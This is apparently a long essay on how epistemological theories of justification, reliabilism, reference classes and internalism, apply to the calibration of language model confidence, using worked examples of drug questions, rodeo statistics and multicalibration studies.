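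This explains which credence to have on a given ground, but some grounds also lead to more accurate credences than others. For the patients with swollen fingers, the expected penalty is 0.21 for the process that uses only swelling and 0.17 for the one that also uses pain. A reliabilist who cares about accuracy therefore has a reason to want credences based on all the available evidence.

### Reliable priors

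Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, objects that all these accounts allow someone to break the rules of Bayesian reasoning and still have fully justified credences. One rule is that credences must obey the axioms of probability, so that someone's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. The other, conditionalization, is that when someone learns e and nothing else, their new credence in X should be their old credence in "X and e" divided by their old credence in e.

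Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a swollen, mildly painful finger. The doctor has a credence of 0.7 that the finger is broken, based on the swelling alone, and a credence of 0.5 that it is not broken, based on both the swelling and the mild pain. Each credence matches its own ground, so both are doxastically justified in Pettigrew's sense, but they add up to 1.2.

But the Bayesian rules are too permissive on their own. Beddor describes Ira, who is certain from the start that the moon is made of green cheese. His credences can be coherent, and if he conditionalizes, no evidence that is logically consistent with his view will change his mind. The problem is his prior, the credence he had before he received any evidence.

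Beddor proposes that a prior is justified only if it is reliable enough, where its reliability is its average accuracy across relevantly similar possible worlds. Suppose it rains in half of these worlds and accuracy is 1 minus the Brier penalty. A credence of 0.9 in rain has an accuracy of 0.99 in the rainy worlds and 0.19 in the dry ones, which averages 0.59. A credence of 0.2 averages 0.66, and a credence of 0.5 has the highest average, 0.75. In general, the most reliable prior in a claim equals the share of relevant worlds in which the claim is true. Priors set this way obey the axioms of probability, so an incoherent set of priors cannot be maximally reliable.

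Beddor then turns to updating. Suppose you look out of the window in a world where things are as they appear 90% of the time, and it seems to be raining. Conditionalizing the best prior, which here gives a credence of 0.9 in rain, is the most reliable of the rules that give the same response to the same evidence. The proof assumes that the evidence is true and that you know what you have learned. On this view, a credence is justified if a reliable enough method of updating produced it from a justified prior.

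For an ideal thinker, this gives the same number as before. If her prior matches the shares of relevant worlds, conditionalizing on her total evidence gives the share of worlds with that evidence in which X is true, which is P(X | S has g) for her most inclusive ground. The accounts differ about people who ignore evidence. In one of Beddor's examples, Art sees a blue sculpture in good light. The curator mistakenly tells him that it is a white sculpture under blue lamps, but Art ignores this. His eyesight is reliable, so simple reliabilism counts his belief that the sculpture is blue as justified. But if he normally trusts curators, conditionalizing would have lowered his confidence.

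The weak point is the standard for "reliable enough", which Beddor suggests is the highest reliability the thinker can achieve on the topic. Tang had already argued against a similar idea. If someone can't reason from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p", her low credence in "not p" isn't perfectly justified just because she can't do any better. By Beddor's standard, a small language model's confidence could be justified because the model is too small to be more reliable. Clifton replies in *Reliable credence and the foundations of statistics* that it hardly matters whether we call a credence perfectly justified when no alternative is available, since poor reliability should prompt a search for a better process. That is reasonable advice for developers, but a patient needs to know how reliable the model is, even if it can't be made more reliable.

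### One question answered twice

Suppose a doctor asks a language model twice whether two drugs interact dangerously, and both times it answers yes with 90% confidence. The first time, it uses only what training stored in its weights (the numbers that determine how the network processes its input). The second time, a search program has added a document to its input. Whether the confidence is justified in each case depends on what it is based on.

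When the model answers from memory, its only input is the question, so the ground is whichever features of the question affect the confidence. These might be the names of the two drugs, their classes, or only the question's worried tone. The drugs either interact or they don't, so we have to treat the answer like Ida's belief about Darwin and look at other claims to which the same mechanism would give 0.9 confidence. If the mechanism responds to drug classes, the relevant cases are other pairs from those classes. If it responds to tone, they are other worried questions, and the model's record on those could be much worse.

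On Alston's definition, the weights aren't part of the ground, because they aren't part of the input. They determine how the model gets from the question to its confidence. But they can also naturally be thought of as a memory, and reliabilists care about where memories come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sally, who read in a good newspaper that broccoli is healthy and has since forgotten where she learned it. Her belief still seems justified, and it would seem less so if she had read it in an untrustworthy paper. Similarly, a model that learned about the interaction from pharmacology textbooks may be better placed than one that learned about it from rumours, even if neither can name its source. In practice, training mixes so many texts that the origin of an answer may be impossible to trace, and the model's record on similar questions is easier to check.

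When the model answers from the document, the ground may include what the document says and who published it. Suppose two thirds of the documents the search program finds are official drug labels, which are right 98% of the time, and the rest are forum posts, which are right 74% of the time, so that the documents are right 90% of the time overall. If the model gives 0.9 to whatever a document says, its confidence matches its ground and is doxastically justified. But the publisher's name is also in the input, and on that more inclusive ground the confidence should be 0.98 for a label and 0.74 for a forum post, so the 0.9 is like the credence of 0.5 in ball 73 being white.

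The reliability of this process also depends on the people who wrote the documents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sanford Goldberg argues that a listener's justification depends partly on how reliably the speaker formed the belief. Likewise, a model could read every document perfectly and still be overconfident because the documents are often wrong. A model could also have the document in its input but answer from memory. The document might then give the model propositional justification for its 0.9 confidence, but that confidence wouldn't be based on the document.

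Beddor's account suggests that we could also describe the two answers by treating memory as the prior and the document as new evidence. The prior would come mostly from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It can play the role of a prior within a conversation, though it isn't one in the strictest sense, because the text already contains evidence about the world. Clifton treats priors in statistics in much the same way. Statisticians often get a prior by asking an expert, which Clifton regards as a fallible process whose output is worth using only if the process is reliable enough.

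The quality of the prior can matter as much as the quality of the document. Suppose the model's memory gives a 0.6 chance that the two drugs interact. Documents report an interaction for 90% of pairs that do interact and for 15% of pairs that don't. After reading such a report, the model should have a confidence of

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 0.9

But if only 20% of similar pairs interact, the right prior is 0.2, and the same calculation gives 0.6. The model has read the document and updated correctly, but its 0.9 is still much too high. Pretraining only partly protects against this error, because it rewards a model for predicting what people write about drugs, which may differ from how often drugs interact. It also doesn't guarantee that a model will combine its memory with a document as conditionalization requires.

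### The case for reliabilism

*Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) sets out the main attractions of reliabilism. The theory fits our judgements about ordinary cases, since the processes we approve of tend to be reliable. Beddor admits that this is weak support, because the same processes also tend to respond to evidence. A better argument is that reliabilism explains why we want justified beliefs as well as true ones. On this view, forming beliefs in a justified way is a good way to get true ones. An internalist can say that a justified belief is probable given the believer's evidence. But if that probability depends only on what is internal to the believer, most of her justified beliefs could be false.

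Under reliabilism, people can also be justified in believing what they see even if they can't argue for it. A small child who sees a dog in the garden can't explain why her eyes are trustworthy, but on Goldman's theory her belief is justified if her eyesight is in fact reliable. For the same reason, a model's inability to explain its confidence wouldn't show that the confidence is unjustified.

Reliabilists answer scepticism in a similar way. A sceptic says you aren't justified in believing that you are sitting in a chair, because you can't rule out an evil demon who is giving you the illusion of it. A reliabilist replies that if your senses are in fact reliable, you are justified whether or not you can rule out the demon. One objection is that nobody can tell whether their senses are reliable. Beddor answers that your belief in their reliability might itself come from a reliable process,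 such as remembering how they have performed. He grants that this won't persuade the sceptic. But the reply shows how such beliefs could be justified, which the sceptic claimed was impossible whatever the world is like.

This reply can seem too easy. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. Each day she believes its reading and notes that the gauge was right again. After a week she concludes that it is reliable. If the gauge does work, every step uses a reliable process, but she has learned nothing about whether it works. Beddor argues that conditionalization explains her mistake. Her only evidence is the series of readings, and her confidence in the gauge shouldn't rise above what the readings alone support. Developers would make the same mistake if they tested a model's answers against its own judgment of what was correct.

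The best-known objections to reliabilism are that it counts a clairvoyant's beliefs as justified because they are always right, even though she has no reasons for them, and that it counts a deceived thinker's beliefs as unjustified because they are usually wrong, even though he has good reasons for them. Its defenders can point to the practical advantage that it relies mainly on truth, causes and frequencies, which can be measured, because Goldman wanted to explain justification without terms like "evidence" or "rational".

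The formula requires a probability that nobody is given. Clifton objects that the accounts of Tang and Pettigrew therefore can't guide anyone who doesn't already know the objective probabilities, and proposes estimating reliability from records instead. Suppose two friends identify flowers in a field, write down how confident they are, and check each answer in a guidebook. Both are less confident in dim light. To decide whom to trust at dusk, we can compare their average Brier scores on the flowers they saw in dim light. We can use the same method to explain what is wrong with ignoring the colour of ball 73. A process that uses only the number has an expected penalty of 0.25, while one that uses the colour has an expected penalty close to zero.

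Narrower grounds leave fewer cases to learn from, though. If half of the flowers were in bright light, the comparison at dusk uses only half the data. If a hospital checked 1,000 drug answers that a model gave with 90% confidence, it could estimate how often such answers are right to within about two percentage points. If only 20 of those answers concern the class of drugs that a particular patient takes, the margin for that class is about 13 points. Clifton concludes that a cruder ground with more data is sometimes the better guide.

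## Over which cases reliability is to be counted

We can follow Clifton's advice to choose a cruder ground when data are scarce only if we already know which grounds to compare. Every claim belongs to many classes of claims, and a confidence can match the share of true claims in one class but be far from it in another. The class we count over is called the reference class. The reference class problem is that different classes give different probabilities, often with no rule for choosing between them.

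### Alfred at the rodeo

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a case that originated with the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. A thousand people attended a rodeo, but only 10 paid for admission. Ten attendees were former Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and 3 were Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout who attended. The probability that he did not pay is 0.99 if we class him as an attendee, 0.1 as a former Boy Scout, and 0.33 as a Canadian.

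Hans Reichenbach's traditional advice is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That excludes the class of all attendees but doesn't settle which of the other two to use, because neither contains the other. Combining them leaves no other cases to count, since Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout at the rodeo. Reichenbach thought that in such a situation we should draw no conclusion until we know more about the overlap.

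With these exact numbers, we can work out by counting that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so at least one payer was both a Scout and a Canadian, and that must be Alfred. If eleven people had paid, the three probabilities would barely change, but counting would no longer tell us whether Alfred paid, so let us suppose from here on that eleven did.

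Roth and Tolbert adapt their definition of the problem from Alan Hájek, who argued in 2007 that it arises even if we don't define probability as frequency. On the classical interpretation, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, so it depends on how we divide up the cases. Alfred's chance of not having paid is 1/2 if the cases are "paid" and "didn't pay", but 1/3 if they are "paid in advance", "paid at the gate" and "didn't pay". On the logical interpretation, a probability is the degree to which some evidence supports a claim, and we have to say which evidence. On the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and we have to say what would count as the same set-up.

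Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as credences, face the reference class problem if they require credences to match known frequencies, because they must say which frequencies. Accounts that require only coherence avoid the problem, because they accept any coherent credence about Alfred. Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they don't explain why anyone should let such a probability guide their decisions.

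Hájek suggests that conditional probabilities are the basic ones. On this view, there is no single probability that Alfred didn't pay, only the probability given that he attended, or given that he was a Scout. This removes the puzzle about which number is the true one, but Hájek concedes that someone deciding whether to charge Alfred still has to pick one of the three. Tang's formula P(X | S has g) ≈ x uses a conditional probability of this kind, and the ground g determines which one.

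### Narrowing the class

Suppose a language model answers 500 medical questions and 500 geography questions, each with a confidence of 0.8. It gets 300 of the medical questions and all of the geography questions right. Over the full set it is perfectly calibrated, since 800 of the 1,000 answers are right. But it is overconfident by 20 points on medicine and underconfident by 20 points on geography, so its confidence is miscalibrated for anyone who asks about only one of the two subjects.

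Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, describe two users who receive answers that all have a confidence of 0.8. One asks about countries and gets only wrong answers, and the other asks about politics and gets only right ones. The first user sees a calibration error of 0.8 and the second an error of 0.2, so the average, 0.5, describes neither user's experience. They argue that a user wants to know how often similar answers with the same confidence are right.

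"Similar" can mean many things. Suppose a doctor asks the model about a drug dose for a child. The table shows some of the classes her question belongs to, with invented figures for the narrower ones. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error if we treat the questions as a sample.

| Class | Questions | Right | Share right | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | ±2 points |
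| Medical questions | 500 | 300 | 60% | ±4 points |
| Questions about drugs | 100 | 45 | 45% | ±10 points |
| Questions about drugs for children | 20 | 13 | 65% | ±21 points |
| This question | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0% or 100% | none |

Each row is more like the doctor's question than the one above it, so she has a reason to keep moving down the table. The percentage of correct answers falls from 80% to 45% and then rises again, so she can't predict the next row from the ones above it. The last row has no useful frequency, because the answer is either right or wrong. Asking the model the same question many times doesn't help, because the correct dose is a settled fact, like the year of Darwin's birth. The doctor has to stop somewhere above the last row, but nothing in the table justifies stopping at one row rather than another.

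Her question also belongs to classes that partly overlap with these. It might be in Portuguese or unusually long, and the model's record on Portuguese questions could differ from its record on questions about drugs. She is then in the same position as someone judging Alfred.

### Measured gaps between groups

Real models show gaps of this kind. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) audits typed decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. They aren't chat models, but both raise the question of how far to trust a reported probability of 0.97. One test was to identify what people wanted from short requests. On 1,000 requests in Portuguese, the multilingual version of one model, Laya, had an overall ECE of 0.045 after temperature scaling. The ECE was 0.142 in the median scenario (a group of requests on one theme)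 and 0.312 in the worst, which concerned dates and times.

Brom and Weigang point out that part of this difference is an artefact. ECE averages the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance variation always adds to it. They sorted answers into 15 bins and included scenarios with as few as 30 requests. If 30 answers were spread evenly, two to a bin, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.23, because the accuracy in each bin could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Real answers usually cluster in fewer bins, which makes the bias smaller. Still, an ECE of 0.312 on a small group is much weaker evidence of miscalibration than the same figure on a large one.

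A fairer test compares each group's calibration error with the error a calibrated model would show by chance. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of model, does this separately for each question. The error was above the chance level for almost every pairing of model and question, and many errors were several times that level. The same model was also overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. This is a problem for any single correction, because a temperature that reduces overconfidence on one question will worsen underconfidence on another.

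Correcting confidence separately for each task works better. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports that the expected calibration error (ECE) of the language model Gemma-4-31B's verbalized confidence ranged from 0.022 to 0.312 over six tasks. Temperature scaling fitted to each task narrowed the range to 0.026 to 0.075.

A model's calibration can vary by language as well as by subject. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared eight families of language models in over 100 languages and found that models built mainly around English, such as LLaMA3, were calibrated only in English. Aya, a model designed to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language.

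The reliability of a confidence measure can also depend on how many correct answers a question has. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives the example of asking which over-the-counter drug to take for a headache. Of 18 correct replies, 6 name acetaminophen and 12 name ibuprofen. If we measure confidence by agreement between replies, acetaminophen gets at most a third, although it is a correct answer. The same method works well when only one answer is correct, but the user may not know whether that is the case.

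The groups that matter may also be ones nobody thought to check. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) describes an audit that forms its own groups by looking for features that predict the outcome. In synthetic patient records, the audit detected no overall error in predictions of illness. But the predictions were too low in one group, which accounted for a third of the total patient observation time, and too high elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in that group, and the errors also differed by race within it. Checking calibration by race alone would have mixed these two effects.

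When an auditor checks many groups, some will look bad by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, 2026) therefore reports a pattern of errors only if it is stronger than a threshold set with decoys. In samples from two public benchmarks, an existing search program found groups with high error rates, but this stricter check confirmed none of the patterns it tested. The check also misses real patterns, and it rarely confirmed the difference in simulations where errors were 5 to 15 points more common in one group. An auditor with a few hundred cases per group may therefore have to either accept false alarms or miss gaps large enough to matter to a patient.

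### Which process produced the answer

For reliabilists, the reference class problem takes the form of the generality problem, since the process that produced a belief belongs to many types, each with its own degree of reliability. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) gives the example of someone who recognises a maple tree through a solid but transparent object, such as a window. The process belongs to the type of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, but also to recognising maples by their leaves, which is much more reliable, and to identifying trees behind solid obstructions, which is generally unreliable.

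Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, explains how a type can be too narrow or too broad. Suppose Jones reads in the local newspaper that he has won the lottery. If the type contains only this event, the process is perfectly reliable if Jones has won and perfectly unreliable if he hasn't. Feldman calls this the single case problem. If the type is reading in general, Jones's belief counts as no more justified than one based on reading a horoscope, which Feldman calls the no distinction problem. In the doctor's table, the last row is too narrow in this way and the first row is too broad. Conee and Feldman add that a solution must be principled, fit sensible judgements about which beliefs are justified, and avoid notions foreign to reliabilism.

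Olsson defends reliabilists by arguing that they don't need to supply a procedure for choosing the type. Their theory is supposed to capture the everyday concept of justification, so it is enough if people choose types in roughly the same way. He proposes to test this by showing films of people forming beliefs to two groups of viewers. One group says whether each belief is justified, and the other says whether the person formed it reliably. Reliabilism passes if the verdicts match. Olsson reads Conee and Feldman as predicting that the second group won't agree among themselves, and he draws on cognitive science to argue against them.

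Even if Olsson is right about people, his defence doesn't carry over easily to language models. People have a lifetime's practice in sorting human beliefs into things seen, remembered and guessed, but no such practice with neural networks, and it isn't obvious that "remembering" picks out one type of process in a network. A doctor deciding whether to rely on a confidence of 0.8 also needs an actual record, so she needs the procedure that Olsson thinks the theory can do without.

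Comesaña proposes classifying a belief-forming process by the ground of the belief, and Pettigrew adopts this proposal. In an example from *What is justified credence?*, someone sees a piece of red cloth on a desk and becomes confident that it is there. On Comesaña's view, the relevant process is one that responds to both the look of the cloth and the quality of the light if the person took the light into account, and otherwise one that responds only to the look of the cloth.

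We can test what the model took into account in answering about the child's dose by removing a word from the question and seeing whether its confidence changes. Brom and Weigang did this with typed decision models and ran into two difficulties. The first is that words can be redundant. If either "child" or "aged six" is enough to produce the same effect, removing just one changes nothing, and we might wrongly conclude that age plays no part. To rule this out, we have to remove words in combination, and a question of 20 words has about a million combinations. The second is that one of the models, Jev, is available only through an interface that rounds probabilities to two decimals. About three quarters of its answers gave one option a probability of exactly 1.00, so many small effects were invisible. Some of the methods could still detect redundant words, but none gave trustworthy margins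 of error for the effect of a single word.

Even with better measurements, the proposal would face a deeper difficulty, because almost any change to a neural network's input changes its output slightly. If the ground includes every feature with any effect, it is the whole prompt, and the reference class contains only one question. If it includes only features with a large effect, someone has to decide how large, and that decision is a choice of reference class. So the proposal probably helps most with models that respond strongly to a few features and hardly at all to the rest.

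Philosophers also disagree about whether Comesaña's solution to the generality problem works for people. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that it fails and exposes reliabilism to new counterexamples. He adds that evidentialism, on which a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence, faces no parallel problem. Comesaña thinks evidentialism does face one. Jeffrey Tolly starts from Comesaña's idea in his account of the reliability that knowledge requires.

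In 2004, James Beebe proposed classifying belief-forming processes by how they work. Two processes belong to the same type only if they solve the same kind of information-processing problem, by the same procedure, in the same cognitive architecture. Many types, some broader than others, meet this condition, so Beebe selects the broadest one that is homogeneous, a notion he takes from Wesley Salmon. A type is homogeneous if, however it is divided, the share of true beliefs is the same in every part.

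All of a language model's answers come from the same network, so the condition on architecture excludes none of them. The condition on procedure would narrow the set of cases, because a model might recall a dose from its training or calculate one from the child's weight, and we would expect these procedures to differ in reliability. But both can produce the same sentence with the same confidence of 0.8, so we would have to look inside the network to tell them apart.

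The demand for homogeneity causes more trouble. The model gets 60% of medical questions right, and those questions can be divided in a way that separates the right answers from the wrong ones, if only by listing each. Julien Dutant and Olsson proved in 2013 that Beebe's rule either fails to pick out a definite type or implies that every true belief comes from a perfectly reliable process. Roth and Tolbert add the practical objection that no finite amount of data or computation could confirm homogeneity, because it concerns every possible division of a class.

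### Calibration on many groups at once

A more modest requirement is calibration on every group that someone can specify and check. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this idea in 2018 under the name multicalibration. A tester draws up a collection of groups, which may overlap, such as medical questions, questions in Portuguese and questions about children. The model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated on each of them, within some tolerance. In symbols, for every group S in the collection and every confidence x that the model gives,

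P(claim is true | claim is in S and has confidence x) ≈ x

A simple procedure achieves this when the answers to a representative set of questions are known:

1. For each group and each confidence level, compare the confidence with the share of claims that are true.
2. Find the worst mismatch, taking into account both the size of the gap and the number of claims affected.
3. Replace the confidence in those claims with the share that are true.
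4. Repeat until no mismatch exceeds the tolerance.

In the example with 1,000 questions, this takes two corrections. The first lowers the confidence in the medical answers to 0.6, and the second raises the confidence in the geography answers to 1. Each correction removes 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02 of calibration error and lowers the Brier score by the same amount, so together they reduce the score from 0.16 to 0.12.

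When groups overlap, correcting one can make another less well calibrated. The procedure still ends, because every correction lowers the Brier score and the score can't fall below zero. If each correction affects at least 5% of claims and closes a gap of at least 0.1, it lowers the score by at least 0.0005, so a score that starts at 0.16 allows at most 320 corrections. The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a million groups need only about twice as much data as a thousand, provided the larger set doesn't include much rarer groups.

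Since the model must fit all the reference classes, the tester no longer has to choose one. But this doesn't determine Alfred's probability. A model can fit the records of all three of his classes and give him a 0.9 chance of having paid, as long as its probabilities add up to 1.1 for the other two Canadians, 8.1 for the other nine Scouts and 0.9 for everyone else. It can equally well give him 0.1, if the other totals are 1.9, 8.9 and 0.1, or any other probability from 0 to 1, if the totals are adjusted to match.

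Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) show in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* that the choice of groups also matters, because calibration by topic can hide large errors within a topic. They estimated the chance that each answer from Qwen3-8B, a small language model, was correct, and calibrated these estimates by topic. For 87 computer-security answers with estimates between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% of answers that were right. But of the 34 answers whose reasoning traces included several plausible options, only half were right, compared with 90.6% of the other 53.

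Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups based on the traces. Another language model answered fixed questions about each trace, such as whether it contained an expression of uncertainty, a revision of an earlier claim or an independent check of a step. The table gives the Brier scores on new questions from four benchmarks.

| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
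| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Traces | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On three of the four benchmarks, grouping by trace worked better than grouping by topic. This gives some support to the reliabilist idea that we should sort beliefs by how they came about and not only by what they are about. The method needs only a stable statistical link between features of the trace and errors in the confidence, so the traces don't have to give the real reasons for the answers.

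Groups can also come from the wording of questions and answers. Manggala and colleagues used a program to sort question-and-answer pairs into clusters with similar wording and meaning, then recalibrated the confidence within each cluster. This reduced calibration error within the clusters by around 10 to 40%. The method starts to fit noise as the clusters get narrower, so they also developed a version that shares information between clusters.

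### When two models disagree

Because multicalibration does not determine individual probabilities, two models could be calibrated on the same groups and still disagree about almost everyone. A hospital that used one of them to decide which patients should get home visits would be choosing arbitrarily. Roth and Tolbert show that a hospital with enough data can always avoid this.

Suppose two models predict which of 1,000 patients will return to hospital within 12 weeks. Half of the men return and half of the women, and half of each sex is over 70. The models give these probabilities:

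| Patients | Model 1 | Model 2 | Share who return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 over 70 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 65% |
| 500 aged 70 or under | 0.3 | 0.7 | 35% |

Both models give an average probability of 0.5 for all patients, for men and for women, so both fit those three classes. Nobody has thought to check by age, but the patients to whom Model 1 gives a higher probability than Model 2 does are exactly those over 70. Model 1 predicts that 350 of them will return, and Model 2 predicts 150. They can't both be right, and 325 actually return, so Model 2 is badly wrong. Raising its probabilities to 0.65 for these patients and lowering them to 0.35 for the others improves its Brier score from 0.35 to about 0.23. The two models' probabilities then differ by only 0.05.

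The general argument has the same steps. Suppose the models differ by more than ε on at least a fraction ε of cases.

1. Divide these cases into those where Model 1 gives the higher probability and those where Model 2 does. At least one of the two sets contains a fraction ε/2 of all cases.
2. Within that set, the models' average probabilities differ by more than ε. The true frequency can't be within ε/2 of both averages, so at least one model is wrong by more than that.
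3. Correct that model on that set. Its Brier score falls by at least (ε/2) × (ε/2)², or ε³/8.
4. Repeat. Brier scores can't fall below zero, so the widespread disagreement must come to an end.

The region of disagreement is thus a reference class that nobody had to think of in advance. The amount of data needed to check it doesn't depend on how much the hospital records about each patient or how complicated the models are. Roth and Tolbert consider two models with Brier scores of at most 0.1 and require their predictions to agree to within 0.05 on 95% of cases. If we ignore constant factors, this takes about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 cases with known outcomes, which is a lot for one hospital but little for a large health service.

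This is a good answer to the worry that predictions at scale are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the models are right about any individual. After the correction, both give about the same probability to every patient over 70, but those who live alone might nearly always return and the rest seldom. If neither model takes living alone into account, there will be no disagreement about it for the procedure to correct. Language models trained on much the same text could easily miss the same factor.

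### Questions without a record

Roth and Tolbert say explicitly that the problem remains for a single prediction. They resolve disagreements common enough to test, and even then the models may differ on the last 5% of cases. The models' agreement about nearly everyone else is little help to a patient in that 5%.

Multicalibration also gives no assurance about groups that are too rare to appear reliably in the data. If a drug interaction affects one patient in 100,000, then 34,000 records will probably not include a single case. The same is true of groups that may be common but are too hard to compute, like the patterns in Fortnow and Vohra's test.

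A record can also stop applying when conditions change. Brom and Weigang used English requests to set a confidence threshold for Jev, above which at least 95% of its decisions should be correct. When they applied the threshold to 51 other combinations of language and region, it met that target in only 8. Ordinary typing mistakes were enough to make thresholds set on clean text miss their target accuracy. Fedorova and colleagues likewise warn against using a predictor fitted to trivia questions for a discussion of politics. They expect signs of doubt in a trace to carry over better than topics do, and their trace-based predictors did transfer well between benchmarks, though each still did best on its own benchmark.

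Finally, some questions are unlike any that the model has been tested on. When a question falls outside all of its clusters, the program of Manggala and colleagues uses the correction fitted to the whole data set. This treats the question as we would treat Alfred if we knew only that he had been at the rodeo. It may be the best correction available from a record, but it can be far off. Suppose the doctor's question is about a drug that came onto the market after the model's training ended. She would be sensible to trust the 0.8 less than the model's overall record suggests, but her reason would be what she knows about the drug and the model, not a counted frequency.

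## Justification as having accessible reasons

A doctor might trust a model's confidence of 0.8 less because the drug is new. She doesn't know how often the model is right in such cases, but she has a reason and can state it. Internalists think that beliefs are justified by reasons like hers. A model's good track record can also be such a reason, but only for someone who knows about it.

### Access, mind and evidence

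The philosopher Laurence BonJour, a leading access internalist, holds in *Epistemology* that whatever justifies a belief must be available from the believer's first-person point of view. He also requires the reason to be complete, so a believer who infers one claim from another must have access to the connection between them as well as to the premise.

Feldman and Conee (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, prefer a version of internalism they call mentalism. It says that if two possible people are exactly alike mentally, the same beliefs are justified for both, to the same extent. Mentalism and access internalism usually agree, but they can differ over a repressed memory, which is part of a person's mental life even though she can't reach it by reflection. They can also differ over the truth that 2 + 5 = 7, which BonJour counts as accessible but which isn't a mental state.

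Feldman and Conee favour a form of mentalism called evidentialism. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) define an attitude to a claim as justified for someone at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence she has at that time. The attitude need not be belief. For example, our evidence doesn't favour an even number of ducks in the world over an odd number, so the fitting attitude is to suspend judgement. In *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?*, Comesaña points out that the definition also covers credences, but objects that it doesn't explain why some evidence fits some attitudes.

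To support mentalism, Feldman and Conee compare pairs of people. Bob and Ray sit in an air-conditioned lobby and believe that it is very warm today because yesterday's newspaper predicted it. Bob then goes outside and feels the heat, which makes his belief better justified than Ray's. Feldman and Conee rightly attribute the improvement to a change in Bob's mind, but a reliabilist can explain it equally well, since feeling the heat is a better guide to the temperature than yesterday's forecast. To choose between the theories, we need cases in which a belief is reliably formed but not supported by reasons, or the reverse.

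### Norman the clairvoyant

BonJour supplied such a case in 1980. Norman is a clairvoyant who, on certain subjects and under normal conditions, is completely reliable. He has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers, or for or against his having one. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City. The belief is true and comes from his clairvoyance, but he has no other evidence of where the President is. Against reliabilism, the argument runs:

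1. If reliabilism is true, any belief that comes from a reliable process is justified.
2. Norman's belief comes from a reliable process.
3. Norman's belief is not justified, because he has no reason to think it true.
4. Therefore reliabilism is false.

Some reliabilists reject the third premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example by Amia Srinivasan about Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent who has dinner at a friend's house. The friend's father is polite, but Nour leaves convinced that he is racist, though she can't name anything he did that shows it. She is right, and has unconsciously picked up subtle cues. Srinivasan thinks that Nour's belief is justified and even amounts to knowledge. This is plausible, but it may not show that Norman's belief is justified. Nour has been reading people's manners all her life and has presumably often found out whether she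 was right, so an internalist could say she has a reason that Norman lacks.

Other reliabilists give up the first premise and add a condition that Norman fails. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) finds several such attempts unsuccessful and proposes that Norman's justification is defeated at a higher level, roughly by considerations about how he came to have the belief. Feldman and Conee warn that the only satisfactory repair of this kind they know of sorts processes by whether they respond to fitting evidence, which is close to evidentialism. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, defends externalists by arguing that BonJour relies on a questionable conception of what rationality and responsibility require.

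Internalists also have to explain why ordinary perceptual beliefs are justified, since most people can't say why their eyes are trustworthy either. Feldman and Conee answer that someone who sees a book has a visual experience as evidence, whereas Norman's belief may come to him without any experience of that kind. Even if he does have visions, he lacks supporting evidence. The rest of us have learned, partly from what adults told us as children, that when we seem to see a book there usually is one.

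A language model that answers immediately with 90% confidence can resemble Norman. It may be right nine times in ten on such questions and have no accessible evidence for its answer. But *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, an essay from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, suggests that an immediate answer usually reflects many human answers in the training text, weighted by how relevant they are and how much they resemble truthful sources. The essay presents this as partly speculative. If it is right, the model is closer to Nour, who responds to real cues that she can't list.

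The model may also have information about its own reliability. Its training text probably includes discussions of how reliable language models are, and a developer could write in the prompt that the answers it gives with 90% confidence on drug interactions have been right 90% of the time. An internalist should accept that as a reason, just as Norman would gain one if somebody showed him a list of his successes. However, the same reason would apply to every such answer and would include no information about these two drugs.

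### The new evil demon

Comesaña notes that Norman tests whether reliability is enough for justification, while another case tests whether it is needed at all. Imagine someone with the same experiences, apparent memories and habits of reasoning as you, but in a world where a demon produces all of his experiences. He thinks he is reading a report, and there is no report. Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer used such cases against reliabilism in the early 1980s:

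1. The demon's victim is as justified in his beliefs as we are in ours.
2. The processes behind his beliefs are unreliable in his world.
3. If reliabilism is true, beliefs from unreliable processes are not justified.
4. Therefore reliabilism is false.

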